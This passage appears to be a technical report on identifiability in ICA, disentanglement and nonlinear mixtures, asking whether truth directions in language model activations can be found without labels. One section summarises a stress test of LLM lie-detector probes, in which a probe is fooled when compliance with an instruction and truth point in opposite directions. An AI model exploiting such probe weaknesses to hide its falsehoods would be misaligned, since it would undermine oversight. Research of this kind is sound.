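# Identifiability of Latent Factors in Independent Component Analysis and Disentanglement, and What It Means for Finding Truth in Language Models

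## What it means for data to determine a hidden factor

A statistical model is identifiable when different settings of its parameters always give different distributions of data. With unlimited data from such a model, one could work out which setting produced them. Identifiability is most often in doubt for models with latent factors, which are unobserved variables that helped to generate the data. Independent component analysis (ICA) is a statistical method that tries to recover statistically independent latent factors from observed mixtures of them, for instance four source signals from four recordings that each blend all four. Machine learning has a similar aim, called disentanglement. More recently, researchers who study the insides of neural networks have also begun to ask about identifiability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) borrows the term from statistics and reports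 that small trained networks have many incompatible explanations that all pass the same tests.

Suppose a researcher runs a language model on ten thousand statements, none of them labeled true or false, and stores the vectors of numbers the model computes along the way. Some function of those vectors may track truth. The question is whether the vectors alone are enough to identify that function, or whether other functions would fit them equally well.

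*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a small example of data that only partly determine a factor. Its method takes pairs of nearly identical statements, one true and one false, subtracts one vector from the other, and extracts a direction from the differences. Without labels, the method determines this direction only up to sign, so the vectors don't show which end means "true". One labelled statement would settle the sign, but it would not show that the direction tracks truth rather than something that usually accompanies truth, which is the harder problem.

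### Activations, probes and truth features

A language model converts each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, then updates that vector layer by layer using information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are the model's activations, and anyone with access to the model can read them exactly.

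A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from the activations. A researcher trains it on labelled examples, and it receives the activations but not the text. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) liken this to inferring from a brain scan alone whether a person believes a claim.

A truth feature is a function of the activations that tracks whether the model represents a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein also require the model to tag the sentence as true or false and then use the tag in working out its output. Under either definition, a truth feature describes what the network represents, which differs from what is actually true whenever the model is wrong. For example, if a model trained on old textbooks represents "Pluto is the ninth planet" as true, a faithful truth feature has the value "true" for that sentence.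 A probe that output "false" would be more factually accurate but less useful for finding out what the model represents.

Role-play opens a second gap. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's default belief as the stance its ordinary assistant persona consistently expresses when it has no incentive to lie. A model playing a flat-earther contradicts its default belief in nearly every answer. The researchers discarded every question whose default answer was factually wrong. That suited their purpose of testing for knowledge the model demonstrably had, but it gave default belief and actual truth identical labels throughout the data, so no score on that data could distinguish them.

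### The generative model and the formal definition

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, write the general problem as

x = f(s),

where x is the observed vector, s = (s₁, …, sₙ) is the vector of latent factors, and f is the mixing function, an unknown function that turns the factors into the data. In their basic version the factors are statistically independent and f is smooth and invertible. Both f and the distribution of s are unknown. If someone could recover f, they could invert it and read off s. With noise in the observations even a known f would give only a probability distribution over s.

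For the language model, x is the activations. The vector s might contain the truth of the statement, its topic, whether it contains a negation, and who is speaking. Including truth in this list is an assumption. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) gives some support for it with a toy world in which each subject has one correct attribute, noise corrupts a small share of the examples, and neighbouring statements tend to be true or false together. A model that infers early whether the text is truthful can predict later attributes better, so ordinary training favours representing truth.

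Now let θ stand for all the unknowns of a model, here f together with the distribution of s, and let P(x; θ) be the distribution of data that they give. The model is identifiable if

P(x; θ₁) = P(x; θ₂) for all x implies θ₁ = θ₂.

Hyvärinen and colleagues illustrate the definition with two models of a coin. In the first, θ is the probability of heads. Different values of θ give different probabilities of heads, so the model is identifiable. In the second, a computer program simulates the coin by drawing a number z from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It prints "heads" if z is at least 0 and "tails" otherwise, and the observer sees only the printout. The probability of heads is Φ(μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives Φ(0.5), about 0.69. A mean of 3 with a standard deviation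 of 6 gives the same probability, so no number of flips can distinguish between these two pairs of values.

The flips do determine the ratio μ/σ. An analyst could set σ = 1 and then report a unique μ, but this choice of units adds no knowledge of what the program does.

### What the data may leave open

The strict definition is too strict for latent factors. The equation x = f(s) does not fix the order of the factors, so even the best-behaved version of ICA fails to meet it. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a weaker definition, in which a model is identifiable up to a chosen equivalence relation ~ on the parameters if equal data distributions imply θ₁ ~ θ₂. The simulated coin is identifiable up to multiplying μ and σ by the same positive number. A model's indeterminacy is the set of changes that the data can never rule out.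 *ICE-BeeM* (2020) adds that an identifiability result is useful only if the equivalence class is narrow enough to support conclusions.

Data can determine hidden factors more or less narrowly. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) uses an electrical circuit as a running example. Suppose that two of the circuit's quantities, the ambient temperature T and the current I, vary independently and produce all the sensor readings. The table lists what a learner might return in place of (T, I), from the mildest case to the worst, and what the same indeterminacy would mean for truth in a language model.

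| Indeterminacy | A possible result for (T, I) | Consequence for truth |
|---|---|---|
| Order and sign | (−I, T) | Truth has its own coordinate, but its position and its "true" end are unknown |
| Rescaling | (−0.5 I, 2T) | The units are unknown as well |
| Coordinate-wise reparametrisation | (∛I, tanh T) | Truth still has its own coordinate, on a distorted scale |
| Invertible linear map | (T + I, T − I) | Truth is one direction among infinitely many, and nothing marks it out |
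| Arbitrary entanglement | Two curved functions, each of both T and I | Truth may be any complicated function of the coordinates |

The order of severity is only approximate in the middle, since a linear map can undo (T + I, T − I) but not (∛I, tanh T). Coordinate-wise reparametrisation can also be harmless or can erase the difference between true and false statements. An increasing function preserves the ranking of statements from least to most true, but Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that in some of the simplest nonlinear models only the square of each factor is recoverable. If a factor were +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, its square would be 1 for all of them.

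The difference between recovering factors as separate coordinates and recovering them only up to an invertible linear map matters most when there are no labels. Such a map loses no information, and *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) treats identifiability up to a linear map as good enough for using two learned representations interchangeably in later tasks. A linear probe trained on labelled statements can find the truth direction after any such map, but without labels nothing distinguishes that direction from the others. Gaussian factors create roughly the same problem even when the mixing is linear, because rotating them does not change their distribution.

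Even the form of identifiability at the top of the table leaves the factors unlabelled. An engineer who separates four recorded signals can recognise each by listening, but a researcher who separated a model's activations into perfectly clean factors would still have to work out which of them, if any, represented truth.

### Disentangled representations

A disentangled representation is a learned representation in which each coordinate depends on only one latent factor. The first three rows of the table meet this definition, and the last two do not. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) likewise treats equivalence up to a linear map as insufficient for disentanglement, and equivalence up to permutation as sufficient because it matches coordinates to factors one to one.

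Researchers use the word "disentanglement" more loosely, and Hyvärinen and colleagues call it vague. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, found no single accepted formal definition, only the shared intuition that changing one underlying factor should change one factor in the representation. They compared six proposed measures of disentanglement, and on one image data set with added noise, most of the measures gave only mildly similar rankings of the models.

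Disentanglement would differ in kind from identifiability even if it were defined more tightly. It describes one learned representation, which a training run could produce by luck, whereas identifiability concerns every setting of the model that fits the data. If a model is identifiable up to order and rescaling, any perfect fit is disentangled. If it is not, a disentangled fit and an entangled one can match the data equally well, and only someone who already knows the factors can tell which is which.

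Which factors count as the real ones also depends on the task, and cannot be determined from the representation. The full circuit of Joshi and colleagues has four measurable quantities, temperature, resistance, current and voltage, but physical laws tie them together so that only two vary freely. A learner that returned only temperature and current would capture everything, as would one that returned all four. The same problem arises for truth, because "true", "true and widely believed" and "true and easy to look up" are all reasonable descriptions of what a model might track.

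### Estimation, prediction and probe accuracy

Identifiability is a property of the model and does not depend on the method used to fit it. For the ordinary coin with a true probability of 0.69, the estimate has a standard error of about 0.015 after a thousand flips and about 0.0015 after a hundred thousand. The simulated coin gives equally precise estimates of μ/σ but no estimate of μ at any sample size. Even when a model is identifiable, a poor method can fail to find the right answer. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that their model is identifiable, but they need a separate theorem to show that their training procedure finds the answer. That theorem assumes, among other things, that the data are infinite and that the procedure reaches the maximum of its objective.

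Small samples can also make recovery look successful when it isn't. A common measure of recovery, the mean correlation coefficient, matches each true factor with the learned coordinate that correlates with it best and averages the correlations. Joshi and colleagues computed this score on pure noise, with equal numbers of factors and coordinates and twice as many samples, and got 0.83 out of 1. They advise distrusting the score once the number of coordinates exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A language model with 4,096 coordinates per vector, tested on a few hundred statements, far exceeds that ratio.

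Good prediction or reconstruction is no better as evidence that a model has found the true factors. For any invertible function h, we can replace the factors s with h(s) and replace f with a function that first undoes h and then applies f. The output is still exactly x for every data point, so the reconstruction error is zero however badly h scrambles the factors. For language models, the corresponding quantity is the loss on next-token prediction. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that models with equal test loss can behave in markedly different ways. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can come arbitrarily close to a perfect loss even though no linear map takes one model's representation to the other's. They saw something similar in image classifiers that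 performed about equally well. Under suitable conditions, this could not happen if the two models' distributions were exactly equal, but *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) observes that independently trained models almost never reach exact equality.

A probe is trained on labels, which are not available in the unlabelled problem, so its success shows at most that the information is present. It does not show that the information has its own coordinate, because a linear probe can undo the mixing and so scores as well on (T + I, T − I) as on (T, I).

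*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes judging a probe's score against a floor that simple features of the input already reach and a ceiling that nothing computed from the input could exceed. Garg trained small networks to pool the results of several studies, and probed them for an intermediate quantity the task requires. When the data changed, the probe's R² (the share of variance it explains) fell from 0.64 to 0.40, while the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share of the gap between floor and ceiling that the probe recovered rose from 78% to 82%, so the lower R² was not evidence of a worse representation. Garg also re-examined four well-known claims about language models, including the claim that they represent truth, and found that the input text alone largely explains some of them.

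A feature other than truth can also score highly. Researchers need statements whose truth is known, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that many other properties coincide with truth on such statements. They describe probes that scored above 80% on common facts but dropped to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. In this report, a rival feature is a feature other than truth that satisfies the same constraints on the data at hand.

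von Klinski and colleagues built a test around one such rival, compliance with instructions. The prompt asks for 7 + 6 and wants the answer in square brackets. The correct answer then appears in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets, so truth and compliance point in opposite directions. One probe, which its makers had trained on plain true and false statements, had separated true from false answers well in role-play, with an AUROC of 0.899. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing.) On the compliance test it scored 0.105, which means that it preferred the wrong answer about nine times in ten.

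A new probe, whose training data included questions with an instruction to answer falsely, scored 1.000 on the same test. The perfect score is not very surprising, because the training data resembled the test in the relevant respect, but it shows that the activations held enough information to get these answers right. The earlier training set, even with its labels, did not distinguish truth from compliance.

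## Why independent factors can be recovered from linear mixtures

The simplest mixing function is a matrix. In linear ICA every observed quantity is a weighted sum of the latent factors,

x = As,

where the factors are independent and the mixing matrix A is an unknown invertible n × n matrix. If two microphones record two loudspeakers playing different pieces of music, for example, the weights depend on where the microphones stand. The recordings determine both the weights and the music, up to order, sign and loudness, unless both pieces happen to be Gaussian.

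### Why Gaussian factors fail

Take n independent Gaussian factors with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the mixing matrix be an orthogonal matrix U, which rotates vectors and may also reflect them. The density of the factors is (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖s‖²), where ‖s‖ is the length of s. To get the density of the data, substitute s = Uᵀx. An orthogonal matrix doesn't stretch volumes, so the formula needs no correction for that, and

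p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖Uᵀx‖²) = (2π)^(−n/2) exp(−½‖x‖²).

The second equality holds because rotating a vector leaves its length unchanged. U no longer appears in the formula, so every rotation gives the same distribution of data. Hyvärinen and colleagues call this the factor rotation indeterminacy, after the same problem in classical factor analysis. With two factors, for example, (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians, and an analyst who found this pair could not tell whether it was the original one.

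Setting all the variances to 1 loses no generality, since A can absorb the scale of each factor. Finding an arbitrary invertible A is also little harder than finding a rotation, because an analyst can first use the covariance matrix of the data to whiten it, multiplying x by a matrix that makes its coordinates uncorrelated with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then the identity, so the mixing matrix that remains is orthogonal. With four factors, for example, A has 16 unknown entries, and the original covariance matrix, AAᵀ, supplies 10 distinct numbers. That leaves six unknowns, which is the number of free parameters in a four-dimensional rotation. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution, so if the factors are Gaussian, the data contain no further information about the rotation.

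### The linear ICA theorem

Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the factors are independent, none of them is constant, the mixing matrix A is invertible and at most one factor is Gaussian, then the data determine the factors and the columns of A up to order, sign and scale. (If the model allows a constant offset, the data don't determine the factors' means either.) Forré (2026) gives a full proof in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* and notes that only one of two competing explanations has to meet the condition on Gaussian factors, because the other then meets it automatically. If one explanation has at most one Gaussian factor, an explanation with several can't fit the data equally well.

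The theorem rests on a result that Georges Darmois and Viktor Skitovich proved in the 1950s. They showed that if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then every variable with a nonzero weight in both sums is Gaussian (Wang and Seigal, 2024, *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis*).

To prove Comon's theorem, suppose a second set of independent factors y explains the same data. Both sets are invertible linear functions of x, so y = Cs for some invertible matrix C. If a factor sᵢ entered two of the y's, those y's could be independent only if sᵢ were Gaussian. Each non-Gaussian factor therefore enters exactly one y. If no factor is Gaussian, each column of C has a single nonzero entry. Because C is invertible, each row does too, so C only reorders and rescales the factors. If one factor is Gaussian, the other n − 1 factors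 each enter a different y, and the remaining y contains only the Gaussian factor. No other y can contain the Gaussian factor, because it would then be correlated with that remaining y. With two Gaussian factors this last step fails, because two y's can each contain both factors in proportions that make the correlations cancel.

The Darmois–Skitovich result itself needs characteristic functions. The characteristic function of a variable s is the average of exp(ius), as a function of u, and it determines the distribution. Write ψᵢ for the logarithm of the characteristic function of sᵢ. Independence of the sums Σaᵢsᵢ and Σbᵢsᵢ means that, near the origin,

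Σψᵢ(aᵢu + bᵢv) = Σψᵢ(aᵢu) + Σψᵢ(bᵢv).

Taking differences of this equation at shifted points eliminates the terms on the left one by one, which shows that the remaining ψᵢ is a polynomial. By a 1939 theorem of Marcinkiewicz, a non-constant variable whose ψ is a polynomial is Gaussian. Factors whose weights aᵢ and bᵢ have the same ratio remain only as a sum. For these factors, *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (2024) uses Cramér's lemma that if a sum of independent variables is Gaussian, each variable in it is also Gaussian.

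### A shorter proof

Hyvärinen and colleagues give a proof that avoids this machinery but requires stronger assumptions. The factors must have finite variances, and the logarithms of their densities, q₁, …, qₙ, must have continuous second derivatives.

After whitening, both the true factors s and any rival set y have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so y = Bs with B orthogonal. Since s = Bᵀy, the log density of y is

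log p(y) = Σᵢ qᵢ(sᵢ), where sᵢ = Σⱼ bⱼᵢyⱼ.

If the y's are independent, log p(y) is also a sum of functions that each depend on one yⱼ only. Differentiating such a sum first by yₖ and then by a different yₗ gives zero. Doing the same to the formula above gives

Σᵢ bₖᵢ bₗᵢ qᵢ″(sᵢ) = 0 whenever k ≠ l.

For two factors and a rotation by an angle t, this is a single equation:

sin t cos t · [q₂″(s₂) − q₁″(s₁)] = 0.

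The condition must hold at every point, so either t is a multiple of 90 degrees, in which case B only swaps the factors or flips their signs, or q₁″(s₁) equals q₂″(s₂) for every s₁ and s₂. In the second case, both second derivatives must equal the same constant. A log density with a constant second derivative is quadratic, so both factors are Gaussian. For a standard Gaussian, the constant is −1. The hyperbolic secant distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and when its variance is 1, its q″ is about −2.47 at 0 and −0.02 at 2. If both factors follow this distribution, q₁″ and q₂″ differ at the point (0, 2), so t must be a multiple of 90 degrees.

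With more factors, the equations together require BDBᵀ to be diagonal, where D is the diagonal matrix with entries qᵢ″(sᵢ). The columns of B are then eigenvectors of a diagonal matrix, and the entries of D are the eigenvalues. When the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors are the coordinate axes, unique up to order and sign, so B can only reorder the factors and flip their signs. If at most one factor is Gaussian, we can always pick a point s where the eigenvalues all differ, because each non-Gaussian qᵢ″ takes a whole interval of values. If two factors are Gaussian, their eigenvalues both equal −1 everywhere, so any pair of perpendicular vectors in the plane they span can be eigenvectors, which is the factor rotation again.

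A factor that takes only the values −1 and +1 has no density, so the proof as it stands doesn't apply to it. Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same steps work with characteristic functions instead. If the two values are equally likely, the characteristic function is cos u, and the second derivative of log cos u is −1/cos²u. This derivative is −1 at u = 0 and −2 at u = π/4, so it isn't constant and the proof works. The linear theorem therefore allows two-valued factors, which matters if truth is such a factor.

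### An example with two-valued factors

Let s₁ and s₂ be independent, each −1 or +1 with probability one half. An analyst looks at the whitened data along a direction at angle t, which gives y = s₁ cos t + s₂ sin t. A useful summary of the shape of y is its excess kurtosis, which for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is E[y⁴] − 3. It is 0 for a Gaussian. Multiplying out,

E[y⁴] − 3 = cos⁴t + 6 cos²t sin²t + sin⁴t − 3(cos²t + sin²t)² = −2(cos⁴t + sin⁴t).

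The table compares this with two other pairs of factors. The Laplace distribution, with a sharp peak and heavy tails, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

| Angle t | Two fair ±1 factors | Two Laplace factors | Two Gaussian factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (a true axis) | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| 22.5° | −1.5 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 45° | −1 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 90° (the other true axis) | −2 | 3 | 0 |

At 45 degrees, y is −√2, 0 or √2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The perpendicular projection (s₁ − s₂)/√2 has the same distribution, but it is 0 whenever y is ±√2, and ±√2 whenever y is 0. The two projections are therefore dependent, so 45 degrees is not a valid answer. Covariance can't be used to detect this dependence because the projections are uncorrelated.

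No variable has an excess kurtosis below −2, and Forré shows that only a variable with two equally likely values reaches −2. A ±1 truth factor would reach it on a data set with equal numbers of true and false statements, but so would a factor for whether a statement contains a negation, if half the statements contained one.

The balance of true and false statements in the data set also affects whether kurtosis can reveal the truth factor. If a share p of the statements is true, the factor's excess kurtosis is 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is zero when p is about 21% or 79%. At those proportions kurtosis can't distinguish the factor from a Gaussian. The theorem still applies because the factor isn't Gaussian, and a measure of asymmetry would detect the difference.

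### Searching for the least Gaussian direction

The pattern in the table is general. If w is a direction of length 1, the excess kurtosis of the projection w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ is Σwᵢ⁴ kurt(sᵢ). The fourth powers add up to 1 if w lies along an axis and to less than 1 otherwise. Forré proves that the absolute excess kurtosis is therefore largest exactly when w lies along the axis of the factor with the largest absolute excess kurtosis (or any such axis, if several factors tie). The usual intuition comes from the central limit theorem. A sum of independent variables tends to be more Gaussian than the variables themselves, so one undoes the mixing by looking for the least Gaussian projections.

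FastICA, a widely used algorithm described by Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), uses this principle. It whitens the data and then repeatedly improves a direction w. In the version based on kurtosis, each step replaces w with E[x(w·x)³] − 3w and rescales the result to length 1. In terms of the true factors, each coordinate wᵢ becomes kurt(sᵢ)wᵢ³ before rescaling. For the two ±1 factors, ignoring signs, a step replaces tan t with tan³t, where t is the angle between w and a true axis. If w starts 30 degrees from the axis, the error falls to about 11 degrees after one step, 0.4 degrees after two, and a negligible amount after three. If w starts at exactly 45 degrees, it stays there, but any slight disturbance sends it toward one of the axes. Once the algorithm has found one factor, it can look for the next among the perpendicular directions.

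Kurtosis is unreliable on real data because it uses fourth powers, which magnify outliers. In a sample of 1,000 points, a single outlier ten standard deviations from the mean adds about 10 to the estimate. Hyvärinen showed in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis* that almost any error function, including ones that are robust to outliers, can be used to build a criterion for finding independent components. Hyvärinen and Oja list applications such as removing artifacts from brain recordings and finding hidden factors in financial time series. Researchers have also run ICA on the activations of language models.

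With infinite data, factors that are even slightly non-Gaussian can be recovered, but with finite data small departures from Gaussian are useless. Sokol, Maathuis and Falkeborg studied factors that are Gaussian apart from a small contamination, which shrinks as the sample size n grows. Their results suggest that if the contamination shrinks at the rate 1/√n or faster, the data determine only the covariance matrix AAᵀ, and the rotation cannot be recovered. On this scaling, factors with a tenth of the contamination need roughly a hundred times as many samples.

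### Dependent factors

Independence is the hardest premise to defend for the factors behind a set of statements. If truth and popularity (whether most people believe the statement) are both balanced ±1 factors and agree on 90% of the statements, their correlation is 0.8. Whitening followed by a rotation always gives uncorrelated outputs, so the procedure can't return both factors, however much data it has. It may return one factor and the part of the other that is uncorrelated with it, or two blends of both.

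Uncorrelated but dependent factors are a less hopeless case. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, replace independence with pairwise mean independence, which requires only that knowing one factor doesn't change the expected value of another. The returns of two assets with a shared, fluctuating volatility can have this property: a large move in one makes a large move in the other more likely but does not predict its direction. Ribot and colleagues prove that A is still identifiable up to order and scale for "sufficiently general" factors of this kind. They also prove that the condition is about as weak as it can be. If it fails for a single ordered pair of factors, then A is generically unidentifiable from the cumulants of any one order from the third upwards. (Cumulants are statistics that extend variance and excess kurtosis to other orders and to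 several variables at once.)

The qualification "sufficiently general" excludes more than Gaussian factors. Methods that use fourth-order cumulants require each factor to have a different one, and methods that use third-order cumulants allow at most one factor to have a cumulant of zero. The two ±1 factors fail both conditions. At 45 degrees, the expected value of either projection is 0 whatever the value of the other, so the wrong answer satisfies pairwise mean independence as well as the right one does, although full independence excludes it.

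In simulations, Ribot and colleagues found that enforcing full independence can harm the estimates and that the weaker condition gives more stable recovery. The weaker condition would relax less than it seems to for truth, because the mean of a two-valued factor fixes its whole distribution. If knowing the topic doesn't change the expected value of truth, then truth and topic are fully independent.

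Another option is to allow any dependence within groups of factors and require independence only between groups. *Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* studies such models, and *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* sketches a proof that the division into groups is unique if no group can be split further into independent parts. Each group can then be recovered as a whole, which is called block identifiability. If truth and popularity formed one group, an analyst could find the plane that contains them but not which direction in it is truth.

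### More factors than observed dimensions

When there are fewer factors than observed quantities, the theorem still holds as long as the mixing matrix has full rank. When there are more factors than observed quantities, which is called overcomplete ICA, whether the data determine the mixing matrix is a separate question from whether they determine the factors. The two questions have the same answer when A is square. For example, suppose two sensors measure three factors, with x₁ = s₁ + s₃ and x₂ = s₂ + s₃. Adding 1 to s₃ and subtracting 1 from both s₁ and s₂ leaves the readings unchanged, so even someone who knew the matrix could not compute the factors from the readings.

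The matrix A itself is often recoverable. Wang and Seigal report that if no factor is Gaussian, the data determine A if and only if no two of its columns are parallel. One Gaussian factor doesn't prevent recovery in the square case, but it can here. They prove that, when no two columns are parallel, A remains identifiable with up to one Gaussian factor if and only if no weighted sum of the matrices a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ, … built from its columns has the form bbᵀ, unless b is parallel to one of the columns. The condition involves only products of this form because a Gaussian factor has no cumulants beyond the second order.

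The two-sensor example fails the test, since b = (1, 2) satisfies bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ. To see the failure directly, let e₁ and e₂ be exponentially distributed, let r₁ and r₂ be standard Gaussians, let all four be independent, and suppose the sensors read

x₁ = e₁ + r₁ + r₂ and x₂ = e₂ + 2r₂.

Two different sets of independent factors can produce identical readings. In the first set, the factors are e₁, e₂ − r₁ + r₂ and r₁ + r₂, and the third reaches both sensors equally. In the second set, they are e₁ + r₁, e₂ and r₂, and the third reaches the second sensor twice as strongly as it reaches the first. The factors in the first set are independent because r₁ + r₂ and r₂ − r₁ are independent Gaussians.

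Almost every matrix A with I rows is identifiable if it has at most I(I − 1)/2 columns. For activation vectors with 4,096 coordinates, that would allow about 8.4 million factor directions. I wouldn't read much into that number in practice. Wang and Seigal's algorithm, which they tried on image patches and protein-signalling data, uses fourth-order cumulants, and in 4,096 dimensions it would have to estimate nearly 12 trillion distinct ones. Knowing a factor's direction would also not be enough to compute how strongly the factor is present in a given vector without further assumptions about the factors.

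### Noise

Hyvärinen and colleagues leave noise out of their basic model, partly because some of the n factors can be noise. If separate noise is added, so that x = As + e, A is again easier to recover than the factors. Forré proves that if all the factors are non-Gaussian and the noise is Gaussian and independent of them, the data determine A up to order and scale. The noise may be correlated across the observed coordinates in any way.

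Recovering the factors' distributions from noisy data requires a further assumption. If s is a fair ±1 factor and e is standard Gaussian noise, a single reading s + e could come from a two-valued factor with noise or from a noiseless factor with the same continuous distribution as s + e. To exclude the second possibility, Forré requires the factors to be Gaussian-free, meaning that none of them is the sum of a Gaussian and an independent remainder. Any bounded factor qualifies, including a ±1 truth factor. If there are also no more factors than observed dimensions and A has full rank, the data determine the factors' distributions, up to shift and scale, and the covariance of the noise.

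Still, the individual values are uncertain. In the one-sensor example, a reading of 0.5 makes s = +1 about 73% likely, and readings from other statements won't improve that estimate. Forré's theorem doesn't cover non-Gaussian noise. One can treat each coordinate's noise as an additional factor, but with n observed coordinates this gives 2n factors, which is the overcomplete case.

### Autocorrelation and changing variance

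Everything so far treats the data as an unordered collection of samples. When the samples have an order or fall into known groups, even Gaussian factors can be identifiable. Adalı, Anderson and Fu, in *IVA and ICA*, describe non-Gaussianity and dependence between samples as two types of diversity, and note that most ICA algorithms use only one.

Suppose each factor is a time series that is correlated with its own past, while different factors remain independent at all time lags. After whitening, x(t) = Us(t) with U orthogonal, and the covariance between the data at one time and the data one step earlier is

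E[x(t)x(t − 1)ᵀ] = U R Uᵀ,

where R is the diagonal matrix of the factors' autocorrelations. This is the same kind of eigenvalue problem as in the short proof, and it determines U up to order and sign when the autocorrelations differ. Take two Gaussian signals with autocorrelations of 0.9 and 0.2, rotated by 45 degrees. The lagged covariance matrix has 0.55 on the diagonal and 0.35 off it, and its eigenvectors lie at 45 degrees, as they should. If both autocorrelations were 0.9, the matrix would be 0.9 times the identity for every rotation. An analyst can then try other lags, but two Gaussian signals with the same autocorrelation at every lag are beyond recovery. A shuffled list of unrelated statements has no autocorrelation at all, so this route is closed for it.

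The other method uses factors whose variances change between known segments of the data while the mixing stays the same. Whitening the data using the first segment gives every factor a variance of 1 there. The covariance matrix of the second segment is then U V Uᵀ, where V contains the factors' new variances, and its eigenvectors give the rotation U if these variances all differ. For example, if two factors are rotated by 45 degrees and their new variances are 4 and 1, the second matrix has 2.5 on the diagonal and 1.5 off it, and its eigenvectors give the angle. If both variances quadruple, the second matrix is 4 times the identity and gives no information about the rotation.

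In a language model experiment, the segments could be sets of statements. Going from 50% true statements to 90% would reduce the variance of a ±1 truth factor from 1 to 0.36. If every other factor kept the same distribution, only truth's variance would change, so we could identify the truth direction from the data, though any Gaussian factors would remain mixed with each other. But popularity would probably change along with truth, and the direction we recovered from the covariances could then be a blend of the two. Changing variances also help when the mixing is nonlinear, but only under further conditions.

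## Why independence is not enough for nonlinear mixtures

If the mixing function f can be any smooth, invertible function instead of a matrix, independence no longer determines the factors. Almost any data can be turned into independent components, and these need not be the true factors. Two constructions prove this. One, from 1952, builds independent components directly from the data. The other, which Locatello and colleagues used in 2019, starts from the true factors and scrambles them without changing their distribution.

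### The Darmois construction

Suppose we observe two continuous variables, x₁ and x₂. Georges Darmois, whose theorem on weighted sums underlies linear ICA, kept x₁ as it was and replaced x₂ with

z = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

This is the percentile rank of x₂ among all data points with the same x₁. Growth charts do the same when they convert a child's height into a percentile for the child's age. At every age the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so knowing a child's percentile doesn't help us guess the child's age, although knowing their height does.

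The variables z and x₁ are independent because the percentile rank of any continuous variable is uniform between 0 and 1. This is true within each group of points that share a value of x₁, so z has the same distribution whatever x₁ is. No information is lost, because x₁ and z together determine x₂. The pair (x₁, z) is therefore a set of independent components, and the function that turns it back into (x₁, x₂) is a possible mixing function.

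For example, let x₁ and x₂ be standard Gaussians with a correlation of 0.8. Among points with a given x₁, x₂ is Gaussian with mean 0.8x₁ and standard deviation 0.6, so

z = Φ((x₂ − 0.8x₁)/0.6).

At both (1, 1.4) and (−1, −0.2), x₂ is one standard deviation above its mean for the given x₁, so z is 0.84. We could equally well have kept x₂ and replaced x₁ with its percentile rank given x₂, and (1, 1.4) would then have the components 1.4 and 0.42 instead of 1 and 0.84. Both answers may be wrong. The correlation would also be 0.8 if two independent Gaussian factors, s₁ and s₂, produced the data through x₁ = (2s₁ + s₂)/√5 and x₂ = (s₁ + 2s₂)/√5, and then neither x₁ nor x₂ would be a factor.

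With Gaussians, this is little more than the factor rotation again, since the formula inside Φ is linear. The construction does more damage when the factors are not Gaussian. Let s₁ and s₂ be independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the sensors read x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂. Linear ICA recovers these factors. An analyst who also allows nonlinear mixing can keep the sum x₁ and compute the percentile rank of x₂, which is

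z = s₁/(s₁ + s₂) if the sum is at most 1, and z = (1 − s₂)/(2 − s₁ − s₂) otherwise.

The sum and z are independent, and each depends on both factors. An analyst who knew that the true factors were uniform would have reason to doubt that the sum was one of them, because sums near 1 are the most common. Replacing the sum with its percentile rank removes this clue. For example, if the factors are 0.2 and 0.6, their sum is 0.8, the percentile rank of the sum is 0.32, and z is 0.25. The pair (0.32, 0.25) comes from two independent uniform variables, just as (0.2, 0.6) does.

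Hyvärinen and colleagues point out that the same adjustment can give the two components any distributions. The components can therefore match the distributions of the true factors exactly without recovering the factors, so no assumption about those distributions, including non-Gaussianity, makes the model identifiable.

An analyst can also transform the data before constructing independent components. Let h(x₁, x₂) be any function that can serve as one coordinate in a smooth, invertible change of variables. The analyst can replace x₁ with h and then construct a second component that is independent of h. Almost any function of the data can therefore pass as an independent component. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, as a special case, any observed variable can count as one.

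Every linear probe on a language model's activations computes such a function. If the activations have a smooth density, the output of a probe for truth belongs to some complete set of independent components, but so does the output of a probe for agreement with a named speaker or a probe with random weights.

### More than two variables

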